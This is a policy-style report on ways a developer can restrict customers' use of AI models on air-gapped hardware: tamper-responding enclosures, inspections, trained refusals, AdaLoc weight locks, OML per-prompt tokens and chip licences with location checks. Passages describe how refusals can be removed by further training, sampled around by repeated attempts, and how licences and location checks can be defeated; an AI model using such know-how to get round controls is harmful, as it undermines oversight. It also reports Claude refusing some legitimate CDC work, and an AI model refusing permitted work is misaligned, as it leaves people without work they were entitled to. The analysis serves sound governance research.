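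When a developer tries to limit its own customer, that customer normally has physical access to the machine. The hospital owns the server, employs the technicians and decides who may enter the room. A military customer can also order its staff to open the machine and forbid them to tell anyone. The enclave was designed to block the provider's software, but Alder needs it to withstand physical tampering by the owner.

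New hardware could reduce the danger, but the changes announced so far do not remove it. Intel plans to phase out SGX in favour of TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*, but TEE.fail and DDRop both worked against TDX. Amir (2026), in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, reports protection for the back of the silicon, but it appears to be for AMD's Versal programmable chips, not its server processors. Preventing TEE.fail would require a new memory encryption engine, and Chuang and colleagues say that combining strong encryption with a terabyte of protected memory still needs research.

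### Enclosures that erase their own keys

Banks have long stored the keys that protect customers' PINs in hardware security modules, which must keep the keys secret even from employees who can touch the equipment. In the most resistant models, a fine mesh of conductors surrounds the circuits. If someone cuts or drills through the mesh, or the temperature or voltage leaves its normal range, the module erases its keys. It has its own battery, so this works even when the module is unplugged. It also works without a connection to the developer, so an air gap does not weaken the protection.

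A tamper-responding enclosure erases the keys inside it when it detects a break-in, whereas a tamper-evident one only leaves a mark for someone to find later. Tamper response is the most technical answer to physical attack, although the developer still has to trust the manufacturer. It also doesn't correct errors in the software inside the enclosure. In 2001, Michael Bond and Richard Clayton of the University of Cambridge showed how to extract keys from an IBM security module without penetrating its enclosure, by misusing commands that the module offered to bank staff.

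A bank's module is often a single expansion card, but a server with eight AI chips can give off around ten kilowatts of heat, so its enclosure would have to let a lot of air or coolant through while keeping probes out. Technicians also need to open the enclosure to replace failed parts. If opening it erases the keys, a broken fan could put the hospital's model out of service until Alder sends someone.

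Putting only the decryption key in a hardened module, as Fortanix does, is much easier, but this protects the key only until the module releases it. A module that accepts a forged report will give the key to the wrong computer, however well its mesh works. The enclosure has to surround the processor, its memory and the wires between them to resist interposers.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists robust protection against tampering among the open challenges for controls in AI hardware, and says this protection may have to withstand attacks by states. The hardware security modules that banks use are evidence that tamper response works at a small scale, but nobody has publicly shown that an AI server can resist a well-funded owner for years.

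### Seals, inspectors and guards

Developers can also use cheaper measures that depend on people.

| Measure | If the customer opens the server | Whom the developer must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-responding enclosure | The keys disappear | The enclosure's maker |
| Seal and inspection | An inspector finds the broken seal | The inspector, and the customer to admit the inspector |
| Guards from the developer or an outside company | The guards intervene | The guards, and the customer to let them stay |
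| The customer's own guards | The guards intervene if the customer has told them to | The customer |
| The customer's reputation | The customer may lose business or later models if caught | The customer to value these more than unrestricted use |

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that governing AI hardware should aim to make tampering evident, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does when it verifies that countries are not diverting nuclear material, and does not require perfectly tamper-proof equipment. This standard is more achievable, and it suits a limit such as the number of chips a country may operate. It works less well for stolen weights, because copying a model leaves the original in place and an inspector will not find anything missing, as they could by weighing uranium. If Alder inspects the hospital's server in March and September and the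 technician opens it in April, Alder may learn of the theft five months later, when the copy is already in use.

The inspector has to rely mainly on the seal, because the server may show no other sign of an attack and the technician can remove an interposer before the inspector arrives. But a broken seal does not show what the technician did, and the hospital could say that the technician had opened the server to replace a failed memory module. Alder would then need a contract that specifies who may open the server and what happens if anyone else does.

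Guards work well in a cloud data centre because their employer also wants to keep intruders away from the machines. *TEE Anchor* argues that tightly guarded locations resist physical attack better, and proposes that organisations endorse the machines they operate. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) notes that ordinary attestation gives no information about the building that houses the machine, so it adds a statement signed by the cloud provider. A checker can then confirm that the machine belongs to the provider and is out of the attacker's reach.

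These proposals would help Alder if the hospital agreed to rent a server in someone else's data centre. But if the server is on the hospital's own premises, the hospital is in the best position to vouch for it. An outside company could keep the server in a locked cage and vouch for it instead, but the hospital would then lose much of the control it wanted from having its own machine. A classified site is harder still, because the military decides which inspectors and guards may enter.

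Concern for its reputation may be enough to deter the customer from an attack in many cases. A hospital that stole the weights would risk a lawsuit and the loss of later models, and it would need several employees to keep the secret. Its managers may also want the enclave to work, because it helps them stop a dishonest technician. They can lock the server room and require two people to be present whenever anyone opens the machine. The enclave and the locks then enforce Alder's limits on the staff, as long as the managers agree with those limits.

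These deterrents are much weaker against a military customer, which can assign skilled engineers to the task and classify the result.

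## Restrictions built into the model itself

Classifiers and enclaves are outside the model, so a customer that gets past them has the model itself. Developers can also build restrictions into the weights, which puts them in every copy. They can train the model to refuse certain requests, or withhold some of the weights so that the rest are useless alone. Trained refusals are much more common, and they work behind an air gap because they require no contact with the developer.

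### How a model learns to refuse

A language model writes by giving every possible next word fragment a probability and choosing one of the likelier ones. If someone asks for instructions for making a nerve agent, a model that has only learned to continue text from books and websites might give a 60% probability to fragments that begin a recipe and 2% to fragments that begin a refusal. The developer then trains the model on many dangerous requests, each paired with a refusal, and every example shifts the weights slightly. Afterward, the probabilities might be 1% and 98% (all these figures are invented). The training also includes harmless requests with helpful answers so that the model doesn't learn to refuse too much.

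Examples can't cover every request, so developers also train models on general principles. In Anthropic's method, a model judges possible answers against the written constitution, and training makes the better answers more likely. The D.C. Circuit quotes Amodei's explanation that this focus on "high-level principles and values" gives Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality". A model trained this way can respond sensibly to requests its developer didn't anticipate, but its refusals are harder to predict than those of a filter with a fixed list of banned subjects.

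What the model learns is spread across its weights, so the customer has no separate program to switch off. If the hospital's technician in the earlier example removed Alder's classifier and got the server to run anyway, the model would still refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent. The refusals would not depend on a clock or key service, and they wouldn't wear off, since a deployed model does not change by itself.

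That also means Alder cannot correct them. If the hospital's staff find a phrasing that gets around a refusal, it will keep working until the hospital installs a new model. A model may also refuse the same request only some of the time. If it refuses 99% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. On a disconnected server, nobody at Alder would see the attempts.

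Training a model to refuse certain requests can enforce limits on content, but does little to enforce limits on the customer's purpose. The model can refuse an analyst who says that a table of phone locations will be used to track journalists, but has no basis for refusing if the analyst leaves that out. A model working as an agent may get more information than a classifier that sees one prompt at a time, because it might read the emails that explain what the table is for, though the customer decides which files the agent can open.

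### Refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention

In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found that Claude refused some of the agency's prompts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California attributed this to the CDC's use of the commercial version instead of Claude Gov. The commercial version has both trained refusals and separate safeguards that can intervene during use, and the court's account does not establish which of them stopped the prompts. The D.C. Circuit wrote that restrictions Anthropic "encodes" into Claude have stopped government users' tasks more than once. The word "encodes" suggests training, but a judge could easily use it for a filter.

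Anthropic said it worked promptly with the government and outside partners so that the CDC could use the model in a way that suited the agency's "mission and expertise". The fix took some time. In an email during their contract talks, Anthropic told Michael that the problem was "almost resolved", and the emails in the court record begin in December 2025. The district court found no sign that the CDC was unhappy with the outcome or thought anyone had introduced the restrictions maliciously or carelessly.

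The cause of the refusals would matter a great deal to a customer with an air gap. If a filter causes them, the developer can change its settings for that customer without changing the model. If training causes them, the developer may be able to help by changing the standing instructions that accompany each prompt, for example to say that the users are public health specialists. If that fails, the developer has to train a replacement model, which the customer has to test and carry across the air gap.

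The episode shows that a developer's restrictions can bind a government customer and can also get in the way of legitimate work. People who study dangerous diseases have to ask questions that would be alarming from a stranger, and a model cannot check where they work. A developer can address this by supplying different models to different customers. In August 2025 Anthropic and the General Services Administration, which buys for the US government, announced an agreement to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government, including civilian agencies. This approach gives the developer another model to train and test, and anyone who steals the more permissive one has fewer restrictions to remove.

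Michael objected to built-in restrictions altogether. According to The Decoder's *US War Department CTO says Anthropic's AI models "pollute" the supply chain*, he complained to CNBC that Anthropic had trained a "different policy preference" into Claude. He said soldiers could end up with "ineffective weapons, ineffective body armor, ineffective protection". I think Michael didn't adequately explain how a model's values would lead to bad body armour. But he clearly believed that the training affects what the model does, and the appeals court's majority accepted such restrictions as a reason to exclude a supplier.

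### When the customer can train the model

According to current research, someone who has a model's weights in readable form can usually remove its refusals with further training, for a tiny fraction of the model's development cost and with little loss of ability. A developer can therefore rely on trained refusals to restrict a determined customer only while hardware keeps the weights unreadable.

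Many customers want to train a model further for the innocent purpose of adapting it to their own work. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* cites a finding that 44% of organisations piloting AI models in 2024 relied on frequent updates of this kind, often weekly or monthly. Alder could let the hospital train the model inside the enclave, then retest its refusals before approving the result. This would be slow across an air gap, and the hospital might have to show Alder the training data.

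Some researchers have tried to make restrictions survive further training. The most encouraging results come from leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text related to biological threats and trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million word fragments of such text. Restrictions added after the main training had typically failed within a few dozen steps. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities from the filtering.

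A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts into the prompt or that it finds with a search tool. An air gap helps a little because it prevents the model from searching the internet, but the customer can still load any documents it likes. The models in the experiment were also small by current standards.

Filtering training data suits only some limits. A developer can leave out much of the literature on making pathogens more dangerous, but it cannot remove a model's ability to summarize phone records without also making the model useless for ordinary office work. Filtering would also have been a poor solution to the CDC's problem. Anthropic could reduce a model's excessive refusals, but the CDC would have to supply any biology the model had never learned.

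In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-examined earlier methods for preventing further training from removing a model's restrictions and found that small changes to the test could make them fail. A developer that relies on such a method has to expect attackers to try settings its own testers did not.

### Models with a missing part

A developer can also deliver a model that does not work until someone supplies a secret. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* describes such a lock, called AdaLoc. Its key is some of the model's own weights and a record of where they belong, not a cryptographic key. The developer locks the model by setting those weights to zero, and the enclave unlocks it by restoring their original values.

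A tiny model with three weights shows why this works. It takes three measurements of a photograph, a, b and c, and gives a high score if the photograph shows a cat:

score = 0.1a + 4b − 0.2c

Suppose a and c are 1 in every photograph, and b is 1 for cats and 0 for dogs. Cats then score 3.9 and dogs −0.1. If the developer replaces the 4 with zero, both score −0.1, and the model can no longer tell cats from dogs. The key is the number 4 and its position.

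Real models have far more weights, but a small share of them has most of the influence. AdaLoc adds up the sizes of each neuron's weights (a neuron is a small unit of the network), ranks the neurons in each layer by that total, and takes the top 5% as the key. In tests of keys from 1% to 10%, keys below 5% were enough for easy tasks but not for harder ones, and going above 5% helped little.

One argument for the design is a bound on the variance of the network's output. The main term in the bound has one factor for each layer. Removing the largest 5% of the weights in a layer reduces its factor by at least 5%, so across L layers the term shrinks to at most 0.95^L of its original size. That is about 0.0004 for 152 layers, but still 0.54 for 12. The bound therefore guarantees little for a shallow network, and the experiments are better evidence.

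| Model and task | Accuracy with the key | Accuracy without it | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer, 100 kinds of image | 81.4% | 1.2% | 1% |
| BERT, four kinds of news story | 87.2% | 25.3% | 25% |
| ResNet-152, ten kinds of clothing, after adaptation | 92.6% | 10.0% | 10% |
| ResNet-152, 100 kinds of image, after adaptation | 88.9% | 1.0% | 1% |

The last two rows show the paper's main contribution. Earlier locks also worked on a model that never changed, but adapting the model to a new task altered its weights and largely undid the lock. After the same adaptation to 100 kinds of image, someone without the key still got between 76% and 87% accuracy under each of three earlier locks. AdaLoc avoids this by changing only the weights in the key, so the other weights stay as they were when the developer locked the model.

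This sometimes reduces accuracy for authorized users. On a test of sentiment in tweets, one language model reached 66.2% when the researchers trained only the key, compared with 74.5% when they trained all the weights. On most of the image tests, training only the key did slightly better.

The researchers also tried to repair a locked model without the key, using up to a fifth of the relevant training data. Accuracy rose to 28.3% on the clothing task, 26.6% on one with ten kinds of image, and 6.1% on the one with 100. These results are still poor, but clearly better than guessing. The paper also cites an estimate that a supercomputer might need millions of years to crack a multi-layer network. This estimate offers limited reassurance because an attacker doesn't need the original weights, only some that work about as well. For other kinds of repair, such as using a locked model to train a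 new one, the researchers relied on the analysis of an earlier lock and ran no new tests.

All these tests used models that sort images or short texts into categories. Such a model is clearly useless if it picks the right category out of 100 only 1% of the time. The results do not show how well the lock would hold on a large model that writes code or plans a long task, or against an attacker with a state's budget.

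The lock also depends on trusted hardware storing the key and on nobody breaking that hardware. The model can answer the hospital's questions only when the missing weights are back in place inside the enclave. A technician who could read the enclave's memory then would get the complete model. AdaLoc protects against this technician no better than encrypting the whole file, which also makes a stolen copy useless without a secret.

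AdaLoc has a practical advantage when the developer changes the model often, because each update can be a smaller delivery across the air gap. If the weights take up a terabyte, a key with 5% of them takes up about 50 gigabytes. Alder could send the hospital a new key every month and leave the rest of the model in place.

### Permission for every prompt

AdaLoc unlocks the whole model at once. Under the OML (open-access, monetizable and loyal) proposal by Cheng and colleagues, the owner would instead authorize each prompt separately. Anyone could download the model and run it on their own computer, but it would give good answers only to prompts the owner had authorized.

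Suppose a nurse at the hospital writes a prompt. The hospital's computer calculates a fingerprint of the prompt, say 4f19, and sends the fingerprint to Alder. Alder uses a secret key to turn 4f19 into a permission token and sends the token back. The model receives the prompt and the token together. If the nurse changes the prompt, the fingerprint changes and the old token no longer works.

Cheng and colleagues define success by comparing the locked model's answers with those of the original. The difference must stay below a small limit, ε₁, with the right token and exceed a larger limit, ε₂, with a wrong one. The locked model must also take only slightly longer to run than the original. A user could delete a separate check, so the test for a valid token has to be mixed into the model's calculations so deeply that removing it would ruin the model.

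Nobody knows a practical way to build usage limits into a large model so that they hold on a computer the customer controls. Cheng and colleagues prove that this is possible if indistinguishability obfuscation works for the model. This technique scrambles a program so thoroughly that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. Known obfuscation methods are far too slow for a large language model.

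They also prove that no scheme is perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorized answers, because the answers themselves reveal what the model does. A further result estimates how many answers are enough to train an imitation:

N ≥ C(d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

Here N is the number of authorized answers, d measures the model's complexity, ε is the error the imitator will tolerate, δ is the chance that the imitation exceeds that error, and C is a constant. Halving the tolerated error requires four times as many answers. The result assumes randomly chosen prompts and leaves out the cost of training the imitation, which could be very high. An owner could protect the model by issuing fewer tokens, but paying customers would also get fewer answers.

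The version that Cheng and colleagues built, OML 1.0, is less ambitious. The owner trains the model to answer secret prompts with secret responses, which identify it. If someone offers the model to the public without permission, the owner can send it the prompts and recognise the responses. Financial penalties, such as the loss of a deposit, are supposed to make cheating unprofitable. Cheng and colleagues call this "next-day security" because it detects violations afterward rather than preventing them.

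That could help against a company that sells access to a model it has not paid for. It would not help Alder with a hospital that keeps the model on a closed network, because Alder could not send the secret prompts. The full version of OML would also be hard to use there. Each token belongs to one prompt, so the hospital could not collect a year's supply in advance for questions its nurses have not yet asked. Alder could put a machine that issues tokens inside the hospital, but it would then have to protect that machine from the hospital, just as it has to protect a key service.

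### What an authorized customer can still do

Cheng and colleagues hope that tokens will enforce an owner's safety and ethical policies before the model answers. But they also promise that hospitals and government agencies could keep their data private. If Alder receives only the fingerprint 4f19, it cannot tell whether the nurse is asking about a dose or a nerve agent. Alder could ask to see the prompt, but the hospital would lose its privacy, and Alder would still have to guess the nurse's purpose.

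AdaLoc does not screen individual prompts. Once the enclave has restored the missing weights, the model works equally well for the nurse and for the manager deciding which nurses to dismiss. Alder can withhold the next key, but someone would first have to tell it about the dismissals.

Trained refusals keep working after the model is unlocked, so a developer could combine them with a lock. But a customer with permission to adapt the model might weaken the refusals, even under AdaLoc. The paper's experiments show that training 5% of the neurons can be enough to teach a model a new task, so confining updates to the key does not guarantee that the model will still refuse. Alder would have to control what the hospital trains the model on, as well as who holds the key.

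## Licences and location checks in AI chips

Trained refusals stay with a model's weights wherever someone copies them. Several research groups have proposed building limits into the processor instead, so the limits stay with the chip. Most of this work comes from people concerned with US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. These controls apply at sale and do little once a reseller has passed a chip on. Nvidia's chief executive told senators on 3 December that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). One network smuggled at least $160 million worth of them between October 2024 and May 2025 (Gomes, 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox*).

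Someone who obtains a smuggled chip can physically open it and has never agreed to any limits on its use. A control that still worked on such a chip should also work on a customer's air-gapped server.

### An allowance that runs out

The research organisation RAND proposed offline licences for AI chips in its 2024 report *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*. A licence permits the chip to do a fixed amount of work. O'Gara and colleagues describe the three parts of the scheme: the licence, a meter that tracks use, and a "throttling action" that slows or stops the chip when the allowance runs out.

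Suppose a chip with device number A-204 goes to a data centre in Malaysia. It runs at 1.5 billion clock cycles per second, where a clock cycle is the basic time step of a processor's work.

1. The factory writes the device number and the licence provider's public key into memory that nobody can change later. The provider keeps the matching private key.
2. The provider signs a licence for device A-204, with the licence number 1 and an allowance of 3.9 quadrillion cycles. Someone can carry it to the machine on a portable drive.
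3. The chip checks the signature and the device number. It also checks that the licence number is higher than that of the last licence it accepted.
4. The meter subtracts every cycle from the allowance, which lasts 30 days if the chip runs without a break.
5. At zero, the chip slows down until it receives licence 2. In RAND's version it falls to 1% of its normal performance.

The signature stops the owner from writing their own licence, the device number stops two chips from sharing one, and the licence number stops the owner from reusing an old one. The chip does not need the date, so the owner gains nothing by setting a clock back. But the count must survive a power cut, so the chip needs permanent memory that the owner cannot rewrite.

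The meter could count energy, arithmetic operations or data moved to and from memory instead of clock cycles. James Petrie, who worked out a detailed version of the scheme in 2024, prefers clock cycles because they are easy to track, fairly hard to falsify, and a good guide to how much computing a training run has used. A regulator could also count several of these at once and look for inconsistent readings.

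The provider's private key is a weak point. If it leaked, anyone could sign licences that every chip would accept, as happened with Sony's keys for the PlayStation 3. The chips could not switch to a new key, because the old one is in memory that nobody can change.

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes a similar licence that the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. A hardened security module in the chip would check that the licence is valid and the firmware is up to date. If either check failed, the chip would not run. Users would therefore have to install security fixes, which owners of consoles and disc players could often put off.

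With a single security module, an attacker has only one part to defeat, so Petrie's design spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block controls circuitry the chip cannot work without. According to Ansari, a block needs about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100. The drawback is that the blocks have no protective enclosure, so each one is physically exposed.

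Intel has sold a milder kind of chip licence, Intel On Demand, under which customers pay to unlock certain functions of a processor. Ansari calls the product commercially viable and notes its similarity to RAND's scheme. Intel's product is good evidence that a server chip can check a licence, but weak evidence that the check would survive an attack. A data centre whose chips had lost 99% of their performance would have a far stronger reason to break the lock than an Intel customer, who would gain only some extra functions.

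### Measuring distance by delay

A licence can limit how much a chip does, but not where it does it. To check a chip's location, a server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random challenge. The chip signs the challenge with its private key and sends it back, and the landmark measures how long this took. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the delay sets an upper limit on the distance:

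greatest possible distance = 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply from A-204 after 6 milliseconds, the chip is at most 900 kilometres away. It could be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres away, but not in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away. Signals in optical fibre travel at roughly two thirds of the speed of light, so the true distance is probably under 600 kilometres.

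If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the limit rises to 4,500 kilometres, which includes Shenzhen. The chip may still be in Kuala Lumpur, because network congestion or an indirect route can also delay the reply. The test can therefore prove that a chip is near the landmark, but not that it is far away. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a regulator could assume a chip is in a forbidden place whenever the measurements fail to rule that out. Honest owners with poor connections would then have to explain their slow replies.

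Replies to several landmarks narrow the area where the chip could be, because it must be within range of all of them. To locate it more precisely, a checker has to estimate how distance relates to delay on real networks, and relying on these estimates makes the checker easier to fool. If the owner has a private fibre line, replies arrive faster than the checker expects and the chip appears closer than it is, though the speed of light limits how much closer it can appear.

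The more serious weakness is that the owner could copy the private key out of A-204, if the hardware allows it, and put it in a device in Kuala Lumpur. The landmark would then measure the distance to that device instead. Like remote attestation, the location check depends on the hardware keeping its key from its owner.

Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that a few dozen landmarks would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. That is very little compared with the value of the chips.

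The method does not work across an air gap. If a courier takes an hour to carry the challenge in and the answer out, the formula shows only that the chip is within 540 million kilometres, so it could be anywhere on Earth. Satellite signals might offer another way to check location, but the owner would have to install an antenna, and the chip might also need a secure clock nearby to detect a recorded signal. O'Gara and colleagues list compatibility with air-gapped data centres as an open question.

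### Nvidia's tracking software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia developed its own location software in 2025. Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) described an optional update that would use the chips' confidential computing functions to show which country they were in. That December, the company announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. Nvidia would not say at the time whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

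On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool uses communication delay and other server data to judge whether chips are where they should be. It already covers more than 100,000 chips, though the largest single data centres hold more than that. Nvidia gave no start date, and the tool is not a remote off switch (快科技, 2026). Nvidia will also keep sending people to check that chips are still at the approved sites.

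The Chip Security Act, a US bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require location checks for exported chips. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* explains that high-performance AI chips would need "chip security mechanisms" before export, and that exporters would have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The draft allows for inspections of facilities, statements from companies, or signals from the chips. As of mid-November 2026, the bill had not become law. It was one of three chip-security bills that might go into the Senate's annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

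The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in private, "yeah, of course we can do this", but never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. Nvidia's order to the neoclouds two weeks later makes it hard to argue that such software checks are infeasible. The association has a better case for doubting that they work against an owner who attacks the chip.

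### The argument over off switches

China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in the summer of 2025 over the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator said unnamed US experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips "have location tracking and can remotely shut down the technology" (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). Nvidia denied this, and its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a company blog post that a built-in kill switch would help hackers.

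CNAS had argued the year before that chip controls need neither secret monitoring nor back doors. An offline licence differs from a remote kill switch because the provider cannot send a command to stop the chip immediately. It can only refuse to issue the next licence. A buyer with 30 days of allowance left can use that time to negotiate or find other chips.

This will not reassure many buyers, because their data centre would still slow drastically if the provider went bankrupt, lost its signing key or fell out with the buyer's government. A year's allowance would make the buyer safer but would also let a smuggler use a stolen chip for a year. Ansari considers the main objection to remote disabling political, since many states will not accept a foreign power's control over computers they rely on. The blogger struct (2024) compares the proposals to DRM, and both are designed with the machine's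 owner as the opponent.

Supporters think controls built into chips could lead to looser export rules. A regulator that could verify where chips are and roughly what they do would have less reason to ban sales to whole countries and would not have to trust each buyer's word. O'Gara and colleagues suggest this could give chipmakers more customers, but they concede that governments would need extremely high confidence before relaxing existing export controls.

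Both sides make sales predictions that suit their own business. The Semiconductor Industry Association and other opponents fear losing exports. In June 2026, three companies told Congress that better verification would bring faster export approvals and larger orders, according to 俄罗斯卫星通讯社 (2026), a Russian state news agency relaying an NBC report. The three companies develop location technology and acknowledged in their letter that they would benefit from the bill.

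### Flexible guarantees

A more ambitious design, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), is meant to address some of these objections. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues proposed it in *Interim Report* (2024) and published fuller designs in 2025. A second processor, called the guarantee processor, would sit between the AI chip and the rest of the computer inside a tamper-proof enclosure. It would monitor all the instructions and data passing in and out and apply rules the parties had agreed on. If someone broke in, it would erase its secrets, as a bank's security module does, and it could also blow tiny fuses to disable the chip permanently.

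A simple licence meter can only count usage, but a guarantee processor could record how much computing went into a training run and which data the developer used. If the records covered all the work a chip had done, they could also help show that no secret training run had taken place on it.

The designers recommend open-source security processors that anyone can inspect, to reassure people who fear a hidden switch. They also suggest that an operating licence could require signatures from a majority of a group of governments, or from all of them, to prevent any single country from turning the chips off. Requiring every signature would protect buyers less, because any one government could block a renewal.

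The designers are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security and on how sophisticated the rules can be. According to Ansari, nobody has published a figure for how much the guarantee processor would slow the chip.

### What exists and what needs research

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 hardware controls by how close they were to practical use. The table lists what is available for each control discussed here and what is still missing.

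| Control | Available now | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Location by signal delay | Software methods that need engineering but no new science | Chips that keep their keys from a determined owner |
| Metering | Counters on the H100 for operations, data transfers and power | Counters that the owner cannot reach through firmware |
| Licences that stop an AI chip | Signature checks at start-up | A working prototype |
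| FlexHEG | Open-source designs for the security processor | A prototype and a proven enclosure |
| Joint approval by several governments | Ideas on paper | A way to choose the signatories and handle one that doesn't answer |

Most of the missing items are protections against tampering by the chip's owner. CNAS proposes adding protection in stages, beginning with firmware licences on exported chips. The next chips would be tamper-evident, which may be enough where inspectors can visit, and later ones would resist tampering. The early versions might deter a company that fears being caught, but would not deter a government that doesn't care who finds out.

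CNAS estimated that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years of work, and Ansari cites a further four years for the new chips to become widespread. If the firms began in January 2027, they would finish between mid-2028 and the start of 2031, and the chips would become common between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Ansari warns that the opportunity may not last that long. The proposals depend on a few companies in allied countries making nearly all advanced chips, and that concentration could weaken.

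### What a model developer could borrow

A chip licence covers every program on the chip. If A-204's allowance runs out, a model the owner trained slows down along with a licensed one. That suits a government that wants to limit a country's total computing power. A developer such as Alder, from the hospital example, wants to limit only its own model and has no authority over the rest of the hospital's work. Alder doesn't make chips, so it cannot add a meter to them.

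Alder could still copy the licence's structure in software running inside the hardware enclave. Suppose Alder signs licence 7 for the hospital's server, with an allowance of 40 million word fragments. If the hospital makes 2,000 requests a day and each uses 1,000 fragments, the licence lasts 20 days. A technician then brings in licence 8. Alder would need a counter that the hospital cannot rewind, perhaps in a hardware security module. Chips with a built-in secure counter would make this much easier.

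A licence of this kind could also give customers a reason to install updates on air-gapped computers. If Alder has found a flaw in the approved software 7c3e and replaced it with d512, it can make licence 8 valid only for d512. The hospital can still refuse the update, but then it can't use licence 8 and will run out of word fragments.

At RAND's 1% of normal speed, an answer that normally takes 10 seconds would take almost 17 minutes, which is too slow to be much use to a nurse. Alder could instead slow the model to a tenth of its normal speed, so that a late courier would be inconvenient but wouldn't cause an emergency.

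Location checks would help only where the hospital has a network link. Alder could refuse the decryption key to a server that replies too slowly to be in the right city. This might expose a stolen copy running abroad, but a copy on a second server in the hospital's basement would pass the check.

None of these methods depends on what the nurse asks. Gomes's table matches controls to misuses of models that anyone can download. For weapons and hacking, the only hardware control it lists is a cap on computing by unapproved workloads. It lists answer filtering as a software control. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chip companies could use hardware controls to enforce their terms of service, but their example is customers who connect large numbers of gaming chips to train AI. A chip can detect how many other chips it is connected to much more easily than it can detect that it is being used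 for surveillance.

Governments may also view these controls differently when they are the customer. Some US officials want to track exported chips to protect American technology from foreign buyers. But the Department of War treated even the possibility of Anthropic disabling Claude in the Department's own classified networks as a security risk. The Department would probably not accept a model that stopped working unless Anthropic signed a new allowance every month.
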